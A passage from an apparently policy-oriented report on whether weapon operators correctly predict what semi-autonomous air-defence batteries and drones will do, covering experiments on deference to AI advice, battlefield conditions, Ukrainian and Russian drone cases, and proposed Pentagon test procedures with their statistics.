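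One alternative explanation is timing. Horowitz and Kahn had published the civilian results by June 2023, so the cadets had at least 22 more months to get used to AI chatbots and their mistakes. The civilians also came from nine countries. The cadets were 236 volunteers from the 529 their course director had invited, and they received a small amount of course credit. The comparison is encouraging about future officers, but it does not isolate the effect of their training.

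### Advice in decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. In two experiments, participants judged whether the people in images were enemy fighters or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information. Participants still reversed their judgements in most cases when it disagreed.

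Such deference can make even people who are good at the task less accurate. If someone is right 70% of the time and changes their answer in 60% of the cases where a random machine disagrees, their accuracy in those cases falls to 46%, because they abandon many more right answers than wrong ones.

Holbrook and colleagues also tested different versions of the robot. Whether it was physically present or on a screen made no difference. In the second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one. Designers could avoid that small effect by making advisers less humanlike, but people deferred to every version.

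People describe their attitude to such advice differently. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethical decisions, participants explained in writing how they had responded to a robot or human adviser. One wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." No participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. Their accounts may be accurate, since someone can doubt a machine's ethics while trusting it to recognise a rifle. But people may also defer more than they realise, which is a reason to record their decisions as well as ask about them.

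The most relevant recent evidence about shooting comes from *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), in which Australian trainee officers acted as gunners operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched filmed scenes of a person approaching and producing either a weapon or a harmless object, and clicked a mouse to shoot. Each scene had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label from a simulated AI vision system.

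In the first round, the labels had no significant effect on whether the 54 trainees made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was clear enough that nobody needed the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 different trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

The trainees found some decisions hard. When a person in military clothing had an incorrect label, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 94% if the person held a rifle but only 32% if they held a camera. In the blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the camera's unusual shape. A correct label should have been especially useful in the clips with a camera, but the labels had no significant overall effect there either.

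The trainees may have ignored the labels because they had been told that labels could be wrong. They were also watching the scene develop, and could form a judgement before the label seemed relevant. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before an adviser contradicted it, which put more pressure on them to reconsider. The two results are therefore compatible, and suggest that the timing of advice and what people know about its flaws may matter as much as whether the decision involves killing. However, the Australian study was small, especially in its second round, and could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

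Neither the West Point nor the Australian study tested experienced weapon crews. Ten of the 81 Australian trainees had operated a remote weapon before, in training or on a mission, and four had combat experience. Both studies are still better evidence about how young officers behave than surveys of the public. Operators who have spent years with one system could be more sceptical of its advice or more used to accepting it.

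### When staying silent means no shot

The next table shows what the main experiments measured.

| Experiment | What the machine did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Reported whether a soldier was present | Reliance |
| Wang and colleagues | Reported "friend" or "unknown" | Belief about reliability, trust and reliance |
| Reiner and colleagues | Highlighted possible targets | Detection and identification, including reliance |
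| Bryant and Smith | Identified friends or showed their positions | Shots at friends and enemies, as a sign of reliance |
| Boyce and colleagues | Travelled with a squad | Comprehension, trust and workload |
| Wright and colleagues | Suggested detours | Reliance, trust, situation awareness and workload |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Advised on the identity of aircraft | Reliance, attitudes and background in AI |
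| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | Advised on the identity of aircraft | Reliance |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Advised on whether to kill | Reliance, as a sign of trust |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | Advised on ethical decisions | Trust, in participants' own words |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Labelled people and objects | Correct decisions to shoot, as a sign of reliance |

None of these tasks included a weapon that could fire by itself, so a participant who did nothing might miss an enemy but could not cause a shot. Participants therefore could not make the mistake that the tactical director probably made in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003. The experiments are much better evidence about the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew accepted the computer's label and fired.

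The Army's transparency model has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues classify an operator's decision by whether the machine was right and whether the operator went along with it, either by accepting its suggestion or by not overriding something it was already doing. Treating these two responses alike does little harm when judging whether reliance was appropriate. But accepting a suggestion is a choice, whereas an operator who fails to override the machine may not know that it is about to act.

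The results on advice don't transfer to a battery in automatic mode, where an operator who completely distrusts the computer can still let it fire by expecting it to wait. Advice is still worth studying, because many weapons do wait for a person and armies are buying large numbers of systems that recommend targets, so deference to bad advice may be the more common danger.

### An experiment that would test the belief

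A suitable experiment would simulate an air-defence battery with semi-automatic and automatic modes like Patriot's. The screen, the aircraft and the accuracy of the computer's labels would be the same in both modes. Some tracks would be real missiles, and others would be friendly jets that the computer had mislabelled as missiles.

The table shows how four kinds of operator would behave, assuming that they have time to act.

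| Operator | Mislabelled jet, battery needs consent | Mislabelled jet, battery fires unless stopped | Real missile, battery needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the battery and checks labels | Withholds consent, and the jet survives | Stops the battery, and the jet survives | Consents, and the battery fires |
| Understands the battery but accepts every label | Consents, and the battery fires at the jet | Does nothing, and the battery fires at the jet | Consents, and the battery fires |
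| Checks labels but thinks the battery always waits | Withholds consent, and the jet survives | Does nothing, and the battery fires at the jet | Consents, and the battery fires |
| Checks labels but thinks the battery always fires unless stopped | Presses stop, and the jet survives | Presses stop, and the jet survives | Does nothing, and the missile gets through |

Each operator produces a different pattern of results across the three situations. Most existing experiments resemble just the first, where only the operator who accepts every label causes a shot. An operator with either false belief would get the same result there as one who understood the battery.

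Operators' actions alone would not be enough to measure misunderstanding, because an operator who ran out of time would look like one who expected the battery to wait. The main outcome should therefore be operators' answers to prediction probes, with the precautions described earlier, such as leaving some runs free of questions. The researchers would report wrong answers separately for states in which the battery would fire and states in which it would wait. The states should include rare combinations, such as automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and some probes should be about what the battery will do after a particular order.

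Varying the training and the display would also help to explain the errors. Half of the operators would take an ordinary course, and the other half would also practise the rare states with an instructor. Within each group, half would use an ordinary display and half would use one that showed the mode and the state of the launchers much more prominently. Since a better display mainly prevents lapses of attention, errors that persisted with it but disappeared with the extra practice would suggest false rules.

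The experiment would need more people than the squad-vehicle study had. Suppose that operators with the ordinary course wrongly predict "wait" in 30% of the states in which the battery would fire, and that extra practice halves this to 15%. If each operator answered one such question, the researchers would need about 120 operators for each type of training to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 75 for each type would be enough if each operator answered four questions and answers from the same operator had a correlation of 0.5.

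Serving crews would be the best participants, though enough of them could be hard to find. Researchers could first try the method on students, who could learn the rules of a simple battery in perhaps an hour. The students' error rate would be a poor guide to that of real crews, but their results could show whether the questions distinguish false beliefs from excessive trust. The crews could then use a simulation of their own weapon, including settings they rarely see in training.

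## How military conditions change operators' beliefs

Most participants in experiments are rested, undisturbed and in no danger, whereas a weapon crew may be short of sleep, under attack and working with damaged equipment. Some of these conditions give operators false beliefs about what the weapon will do, while others stop them from using what they know. Better information helps correct false beliefs, but it does little for an operator who has no time to recall what they already know.

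### Time pressure

Time pressure mainly stops operators from using what they know. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has about 15 seconds to stop a shot. Suppose an operator needs six seconds to judge whether a track is a friendly jet, and four more to decide and press the button. An operator who already expects the battery to fire has five seconds to spare. One who must first spend eight seconds checking the mode and working out what it implies is three seconds too late. Both would predict the shot correctly if they had no time limit.

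Time pressure may also lead an operator to skip the check and assume that the battery is in its usual mode. That assumption is wrong if somebody has changed the mode.

Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, argues that modern weapons give people more information to consider and less time to make decisions about lethal force. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, opens with an invented attack in which a destroyer has less than five seconds' warning of incoming missiles. With so little time, the crew's beliefs matter mainly before the attack, when they decide how much the ship may do on its own.

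### Fatigue and quiet watches

A Ukrainian drone pilot with the call sign "Engineer" said in ArmyInform's *Three Destroyed “Buks” in One Day* (2026) that the hardest thing physically was going without sleep for a long time while having to concentrate and avoid mistakes. His account is good evidence that drone crews work while exhausted, but he did not describe misjudging what a drone would do.

Boredom can have a similar effect to exhaustion. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, working on a problem with Royal Air Force radar operators, found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour.

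An operator who is tired or bored probably still knows the rules, but is more likely to miss a change of mode. The operator can remain wrong about the mode even after resting, because they do not know that it changed.

Long periods without failures can also make operators complacent. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites work by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, who argued that the more reliable a machine is, the more harm its rare failures do, because repeated success discourages people from checking it. A complacent crew may know that the battery is about to fire but make the mistake of assuming, without checking, that the target must be hostile.

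### Expecting an attack

Expecting an attack mostly changes what operators think they are looking at. Suppose a missile is three times as likely as a friendly jet to produce a particular radar track. An operator who initially saw a 10% chance of a missile should raise that to 25% after seeing the track. One who expected an attack and started at 50% should raise it to 75%. These operators may have the same understanding of what the weapon will do and still disagree about what the object is.

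The threat of attack also affects how commanders set their weapons, which can lead operators to misjudge how autonomous those weapons are. Montgomery writes that the US Navy expects sailors to trust human judgement over the machine in peacetime, but in wartime their survival depends on trusting the machine. In the fictional attack, the crew has set the Aegis combat system to require an operator's permission before firing, which Montgomery describes as standard practice on such missions. A sailor used to that setting could still expect the system to wait for permission after the captain has changed it.

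Sailors might also make the reverse mistake and assume that the captain has switched on automatic firing because they know they are in dangerous waters. Montgomery is particularly concerned with places such as the South China Sea, where it is hard to say whether a ship is at peace. A crew there cannot safely infer the setting from the situation and has to check it.

### Handovers, faults and divided command

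When one crew relieves another, the people who know about recent changes leave. Gettysburg's new watch, for example, did not know that its identification equipment had been failing. Suppose that a battery changes crews three times a day and that each handover has a 2% chance of leaving the new crew wrong about the mode. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one such error is 84% (1 − 0.98^90). If each crew begins by reading the mode aloud from the display, it corrects the false belief within a minute instead of holding it for a whole shift.

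Degraded equipment is harder to deal with, because the rules operators learn usually describe a system in working order. Hawley and colleagues cite the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who pointed out that instructors cannot simulate a fault nobody knows about. Even when designers can foresee a fault, they may not know how the system will behave until the fault occurs. An operator who has learned everything in the manual may therefore still have no sound basis for predicting what the system will do.

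Warnings can help with known faults. According to Hawley and colleagues, Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance what kind of errors it makes and why. Operators would learn this from a warning that a battery has stopped receiving identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, but not from a general caution that it "may be unreliable".

When authority is divided, people can wrongly predict what a weapon will do even if they are well trained and the equipment works. The person at the console may know that a battery is in automatic mode, while the officer who gives the order knows only that it is a precaution. They could foresee an unwanted launch only by combining what they know. The 2003 order to ready the launchers may have been such a case. Officers can reduce the risk by stating the result they want, such as "ready the launchers,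 but do not fire", so that the person at the console can object if readying them would cause a launch.

### Short training, turnover and new software

Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to qualify for several demanding jobs. They based the American Patriot figures on conversations with experts, and all the figures describe practice in the mid-2000s.

| Job | Time to qualify | Main stages |
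|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About four months of courses, then as little as four months in a unit |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with time in a unit |
| US air traffic controller for en-route flights | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years of apprenticeship |

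The report also quotes Donald Norman's estimate that mastering a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time effort. At that rate, eight months is about 1,700 hours. However, operators do not need 5,000 hours to learn that a battery in automatic mode fires unless stopped.

Short training limits the number of unusual situations an operator meets before taking charge. Suppose a rare situation occurs at random, on average once every 18 months. After eight months, 64% of trainees would not have seen it, compared with 18% after 31 months. The real difference would be smaller, because trainees spend some of that time in classrooms. Hawley and colleagues write that trainees who are not taught a good mental model will build their own, which may be wrong.

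Turnover keeps crews near the beginning of this process. Air traffic controllers who move to another centre must restart their on-the-job training, although experienced ones can finish it faster. Israeli Patriot operators take regular practical exams after qualifying, and those who fail lose their place on alert crews. Under these rules, instructors and examiners would catch false beliefs about autonomy only if they asked about them. Hawley and colleagues did not test whether Israeli crews predict their batteries' behaviour better than American crews do.

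Software updates can make correct beliefs false, as they did with airliners' autopilots, and the risk grows with each update. If a weapon receives four updates a year, and each has a 10% chance of changing a rule that its operators use, there is a 57% chance that at least one such rule will change within two years. A veteran may be slower than a recruit to accept the new rule, because the veteran has seen the old one work many times.

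### Jamming and lost links

Jamming is so common in Ukraine that a lost link is often a normal part of an attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for the 413th regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before impact, partly because of jamming and partly because of how the drones work (summarised in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*). The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellite.

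Someone who commits a drone to an attack also accepts whatever happens if the link fails, whether or not they know what that will be.

| After losing its link, the drone | The operator has in effect authorised | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its launch area | An attack only while the link lasts | The target escapes while troops are counting on a strike |
| Circles until the link returns | A later attack, if the operator reconnects and confirms it | Civilians or friendly troops arrive in the meantime |
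| Holds its last course | An attack on whatever lies at the end of that course | The target moves and the drone hits something else |
| Follows the target the operator marked | An attack on that target wherever it goes | Civilians come close and nobody can call the drone off |
| Searches for a target by itself | An attack on anything its software recognises as a target | It picks something the operator has never seen |

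Many Ukrainian drones, like the Switchblade 600, can keep following a marked target after losing the link to their operator. Zhluktenko described this "target lock" as very useful. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a pilot called Mex recalls a strike from 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said there was "absolutely no way" his unit could have hit it without the extra guidance.

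Both men appear to understand what target lock does, and Mex was counting on it. But they were describing cases where the feature worked well, and units and journalists have more reason to publicise such cases than attacks that surprised the operator. Their testimony shows that some experienced operators hold correct beliefs about lost-link behaviour, but it cannot be used to estimate how many do.

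Operators may also learn less from frequent practice than it seems. They often lose the link to the drone, but when the video fails they cannot see what the drone does next. They may have to infer this from a second drone's camera or from the damage.

Operators can misjudge a drone's autonomy from the strikes they have seen. TWZ's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* argues that claims of automated strikes in two videos of small Ukrainian drones are overblown. After the link weakened or broke, an autopilot kept each drone on course, but the footage does not show whether the drone was also tracking its target. One target was a parked car, which a drone could hit without tracking it. A car moving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel about 33 metres in three seconds, so a drone that merely held its course would probably miss. An operator who had seen only strikes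 on parked vehicles could easily believe that the drone follows moving ones.

The drones in Operation Spiderweb seem to have behaved differently when they lost their signal. Operators picked the targets while the link held. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. An operator whose link never failed would not have seen that behaviour.

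Some drones change mode even without jamming. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. An operator who doesn't notice the change may think they are still steering.

Operators may not be able to predict what a drone will do from its manufacturer's description. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a representative of the drone maker KrattWorks says that a drone whose satellite navigation is jammed can decide "somewhat" for itself whether to return home or fly on until it regains the signal. To predict which it will do, an operator would need to know how the software selects between the two.

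Lost-link behaviour can also change from one attack to the next. On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who said that a Shahed drone that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel. He said that Russia used a different algorithm that day, and that jamming left the drones to attack essentially "anywhere" using their own guidance. Beskrestnov was inferring this from the defenders' side. If he is right, defenders who cut a drone's link can make it more autonomous, and a Russian operator who knew only the usual algorithm would have predicted the drones' behaviour wrongly.

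Ukraine has made such predictions less important by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Their operators can usually watch and steer until impact, but they still need to know what the drone will do if the cable snaps.

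An operator who misunderstands what a drone will do when it loses its control link is already wrong at launch. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone does something the operator did not expect, and the operator can no longer correct the mistake. An operator who knows that the drone will keep attacking can decide not to launch it near friendly troops, but one who expects it to break off has no reason to hold back.

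### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, and killed three civilians. On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation of the strike. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts and officials believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that software then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. The drone hit neither the station nor the tanks, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building.

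The evidence comes from wreckage and radio monitoring. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the drones but no antennas for an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

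The missing antennas do not prove that the software chose the object, because a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is much stronger evidence, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian specialists for what it contained. The American reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode. Because the drone hit a wall, the point of impact does not show what it was aiming at.

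Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Rzeczpospolita quotes CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar, who said more cautiously that the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up. All these articles rely on the same investigation, so they do not confirm one another. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* offers some separate support by describing another Russian drone, the V2U, that lacks the parts needed for operator control and appears to select targets independently. This makes an autonomous strike on 6 July plausible but does not establish that one occurred.

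Whether the drone was semi-autonomous under the American definition depends on what counts as the target. If the operators selected the petrol station and the software could choose only where to hit it, a person had arguably selected the target. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on the way, it was autonomous, and operators who thought it could attack only the station would have misunderstood what they were launching. They could not have corrected the mistake in flight, because they had no link to the drone.

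The investigators examined the drones but not the people who launched them, so the strike is not evidence that the operators misunderstood the software. They may have known exactly how it worked. Local officials told the newspaper that Russia had also attacked other petrol stations and propane tanks in the area, which suggests that Russia meant to hit this kind of target.

Investigators of similar strikes may have even less evidence. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could at least read the computer, but learning what the operators expected would require their testimony, instructions or training material.

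### What service members say

Researchers have asked many service members about autonomous weapons, but mostly whether they would accept or trust them. A team from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, for example, interviewed 47 active-duty military students, mainly with open-ended questions about their opinions of autonomous systems. The university's press release, *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, emphasises transparency, but Kristin Weger and colleagues name ease of use and reliability as the significant factors in the abstract of their journal article, whatever the level of automation.

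The difference in emphasis matters little for beliefs about autonomy, because all three factors concern willingness to use a system. In one example from the press release, troops would accept an Xbox controller more readily than an unfamiliar one with random buttons. A familiar controller could make a drone easier to fly without teaching operators what the drone does when the link fails. It could even lead them to predict the wrong result if a button works differently than it does in a game.

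*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) reports surveys of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, conducted after field exercises and online. Of the 88 who answered open questions about lethal autonomous weapons, some said they would never use one, while others would let AI identify, target and attack. In a group of 22, soldiers said on average that an AI would need to be 70–80% confident before they acted on its output. Respondents also wanted emergency stops and displays of what the system was doing.

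The soldiers wanted to know how a weapon tells friend from foe, how accurate it is, how often it has succeeded and at what range it is safe. They also asked about its capabilities, which might include what it does if nobody acts, but Mezzacappa and colleagues do not list that separately. The researchers acknowledge that they should have distinguished more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. To reduce abstract speculation, they recommend asking soldiers about specific functions of a system the soldiers have used, or at least seen demonstrated.

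*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes American service members as generally sceptical of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

Answers like these show what soldiers want from a weapon, but not how well they can predict what it will do. An interviewer could test this by asking a drone pilot what a particular model does if the link fails three seconds before impact, and checking the answer against the drone's actual behaviour. If 12 of 47 people answered wrongly, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 15% to 40%, so even a sample this small could show that the problem was not rare.

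### When military operators do better

Other features of military life make operators' beliefs more accurate. The West Point cadets misjudged an algorithm's advice less often than civilians did, which is tentative evidence of this. Drone pilots in Ukraine use their weapons in combat far more often than most air-defence crews do, so they should know the weapons' common behaviours unusually well, even if they seldom see what happens after the link fails.

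Crew members can also check one another. Hawley and colleagues recommend training like the airlines' crew resource management, which teaches people to use everyone's information and is one of aviation's main defences against human error. After more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy concluded that Aegis crews needed to train as teams and practise adapting to ambiguous situations.

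Checklists and cross-checks are best at correcting beliefs about the weapon's current state, such as its mode. They are less effective at correcting a false rule that the whole crew was taught. Drills have a similar limit. Hawley and colleagues warn that crews may treat a surprise added to an exercise as one more fault to memorise, and be no better prepared for a different surprise.

Distrust can protect operators from bad advice, but it can also lead them to switch off automation they need. Hawley and colleagues cite Lee and Moray's finding that people do not use a system they distrust if they have the choice. This is sometimes sensible, since Wickens and colleagues found that aids that were right less than 75% of the time were worse than no aid.

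An operator who distrusts a battery's automatic mode and switches to semi-automatic may fully understand both modes. The switch is still dangerous because missiles may arrive faster than the crew can authorise each shot. If the operator has not told the commander about the switch, the commander may also expect the battery to fire without waiting for authorisation.

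## Testing operators' understanding before a weapon is fielded

Testers could catch many of these false beliefs before a weapon is fielded by showing it to ordinary crews and asking them what it will do next. American rules come close to requiring this. One Pentagon manual tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict a system's actions, but it does not specify how to measure that or how many wrong predictions are too many.

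### What the American rules require

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, including the base and ship defences that are exempt from special senior review. The Department of Defense requires realistic testing during development and again in operational tests, in which military users operate the weapon in combat-like conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.

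The directive also requires displays and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". It suggests clearly showing "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". Such a display would tell operators most of what they need to know about default behaviour. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

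The directive requires the armed services to certify operators' training and review it periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". It doesn't require anyone to measure that understanding, so a service could probably meet the certification rule by recording who finished the course. But most of the Boeing 737 pilots in Sarter and Woods's study had finished their training, and many were still wrong about what the throttles would do by default.

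The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate how well users can "predict and interpret actions" of the system, including when it is working outside its expected limits. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual lists users' confidence in the system separately, so a high trust score would not meet the other requirements.

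The manual requires test teams to measure operators' beliefs, but it does not prescribe prediction probes, a number of trials or a pass mark. A team might comply by asking crews to rate how predictable they found the weapon, which would not reveal operators who were confident but wrong. The manual also covers less than the directive. It may exclude semi-autonomous weapons with no AI, although their operators can still misjudge what the weapon will do when its communications link fails.

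The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice but isn't binding. It recommends checking whether people know which tasks are theirs and which are the machine's, and measuring their awareness of the situation under stress, heavy workload and fatigue. When a system waits for a human decision, testers should concentrate on whether the interface helps people make a good one. When a system acts under supervision, they should check whether it alerts people to problems and whether people respond well.

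A battery like Patriot can operate in either of two modes, so testing each mode separately is not enough. A crew could do well in both tests because the testers told them which mode the battery was in, then make mistakes in service when they have to work that out themselves. The guidebook describes the Pentagon's models and measures of human-machine teamwork as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

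### Errors that came back in Patriot's tests

Crews can pass a scripted test without understanding the weapon. Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 recurred in later Patriot tests, particularly in off-script situations that operators had not trained for. Similar incidents had occurred in tests between the 1991 Gulf War and 2003, and Hawley says the Army did not act on them.

Hawley gives no counts and does not describe the incidents. Crews may have accepted a wrong label, as in the Tornado shootdown, or given an order without realising what it would do, as probably happened in the F/A-18 shootdown. Off-script events are also probably harder to handle, so workload could explain some of the errors. Prediction probes in the same tests would have helped to separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the errors appeared mainly when events departed from the script, so a fully scripted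 test will probably miss them.

Hawley also complains that the Pentagon leaves most serious evaluation until formal tests just before major reviews, when development is nearly complete. By then there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. If testers then discover that half the crews misunderstand a mode, the developers will probably add a warning to the manual instead of improving the mode. Testers could ask prediction questions years earlier, since these need only a prototype or a simulator. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the technology's own performance and neglected how it works with its operators.

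### A procedure for testing crews

Testers would begin by listing the states in which the weapon's default behaviour differs. Adding two variables would make the eight-state battery from earlier in the report a little more realistic. One is a consent lock, similar to Patriot's Weapon Safe, which holds every shot until an operator approves it. The other is whether IFF is working. The radar can now show nothing, a hostile missile or a friendly jet. Combined with the mode and the launcher, these variables give 48 states.

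Suppose the battery fires without an order only when it is in automatic mode, the launcher is ready, the lock is off and it gets no IFF reply from an object on its radar. Under this rule, it fires without an order in three of the 48 states: at a missile with IFF working, at a missile with IFF broken, and at a friendly jet with IFF broken.

The most useful states to test are the three in which the battery fires without an order and the 12 that differ from one of them in a single respect. An operator who thinks the battery never fires without an order will be wrong about all three firing states. An operator who has forgotten about the lock will be right about those but wrong about the three others in which only the lock prevents a shot.

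In nine of the 12 waiting states, the battery would fire if somebody switched it to automatic, readied the launcher or released the lock. Testers should therefore also ask operators what each of those orders would do. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown would probably have got such a question wrong.

A real weapon has too many states to list by hand, but model checking can find some of the important ones. The guidebook also describes boundary-search tools, which look for conditions where a small change makes a simulated system behave very differently.

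Each state then needs a scenario that produces it in a way that could happen in a real unit. For example, an officer at another console could change the mode, or the outgoing crew could leave the lock off. The manual recommends combining real equipment with simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, so that testing doesn't endanger a real jet.

The test crews should be ordinary ones, including some who have just arrived and some who have returned from other posts, because a test before fielding has to show how the weapon will perform with the crews who will use it. Hawley recommends trying out designs with expert operators, which makes sense for finding out whether an interface can work at all. The officers who give crews their orders should also take part in the test before fielding, since the order in the F/A-18 shootdown came from the battalion's command centre.

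At chosen moments, testers pause the scenario and ask each operator, before anyone confers, what the weapon will do. Other crews go through the same scenarios without questions so testers can see whether they act in time.

Some test runs should surprise the crews. The test director could start an attack early, during a shift change, or order a launcher to ready status "as a precaution". Each crew should face a given surprise only once, because they will expect it the second time.

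Other runs should use degraded equipment. The guidebook recommends failure-path testing, in which testers subject a system to invalid inputs, wrong commands and network failures to see whether it fails safely. Testers could use the same faults to test the crew's understanding, by asking them after each fault what the weapon will now do. They should pay particular attention to intermittent faults like those in Gettysburg's IFF.

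The directive requires that a weapon be tested again after a software update and that the tests identify any new "operating states". The Pentagon's test office can order further tests of how the weapon behaves in each new or revised state. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need a new operational test.

These are sensible triggers for questioning crews again, but the tests themselves show only what the weapon does. The same is true of the guidebook's regression tests, which rerun old checks after each code change. A crew that learned the previous version could still misunderstand a battery that passed every test.

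A repeat test after an update can be short. If the update changes the default behaviour in two of the 15 states, testers could ask about those two, the states closest to them and a few that have not changed. They would include unchanged states because operators who hear about an update may wrongly conclude that other rules have changed too.

### How many clean runs are enough

If crews' true error rate is p, the chance that they make no wrong predictions in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When they make none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

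If operators make no errors in 60 trials, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires about 300 error-free trials. With one error, 60 trials give a bound of 7.7%, and a 1% bound requires 473 trials.

Requiring a perfect record would also fail many good crews. Crews with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the test was meant to allow, would complete 300 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. Testers can avoid this by allowing a few errors and running more trials.

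The rate of a particular error can be estimated only from trials in which operators could make it. If the battery would fire in just ten of 60 scenes, then 60 correct answers include only ten that test whether operators wrongly expect it to wait. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of that error is therefore 26%, rather than the 5% that 60 such trials would give.

Repeated runs by one crew also provide less evidence than the same number of runs by different crews, because they are not independent. A crew will probably give the same answer every time, whether the rule it believes is right or wrong. Sixty correct answers from one crew show that this crew understands the weapon, but they are weak evidence that other crews do.

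The table shows how the upper bound after 60 clean runs depends on the number of crews. A correlation of 1 means a crew is either always right or always wrong, while 0.5 means its answers are partly consistent.

| Crews | Runs per crew | Upper bound, correlation 0.5 | Upper bound, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 3 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 6 | 16% | 26% |
| 4 | 15 | 33% | 53% |
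| 1 | 60 | 78% | 95% |

These figures come from a standard approximation, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per crew and ρ is the correlation. If a test produces no errors, testers cannot estimate the correlation from it, because every crew gave the same answers. They have to assume a value or take one from earlier tests, and a cautious tester would assume a high one. Even separate crews are not fully independent if the same instructor taught them all.

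A new weapon may not have 60 crews, let alone 300. If it has 40, testers can question all of them and don't have to generalize from a sample. The services already have to certify operators' training, so they could add prediction questions to the certification. At two minutes a question, an operator could cover all 15 states in half an hour. Examiners would need to keep changing the scenarios, or answering the questions would become another rote drill.

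### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The director's office also issued the manual that requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict a system's actions. The office lost most of its staff in 2025.

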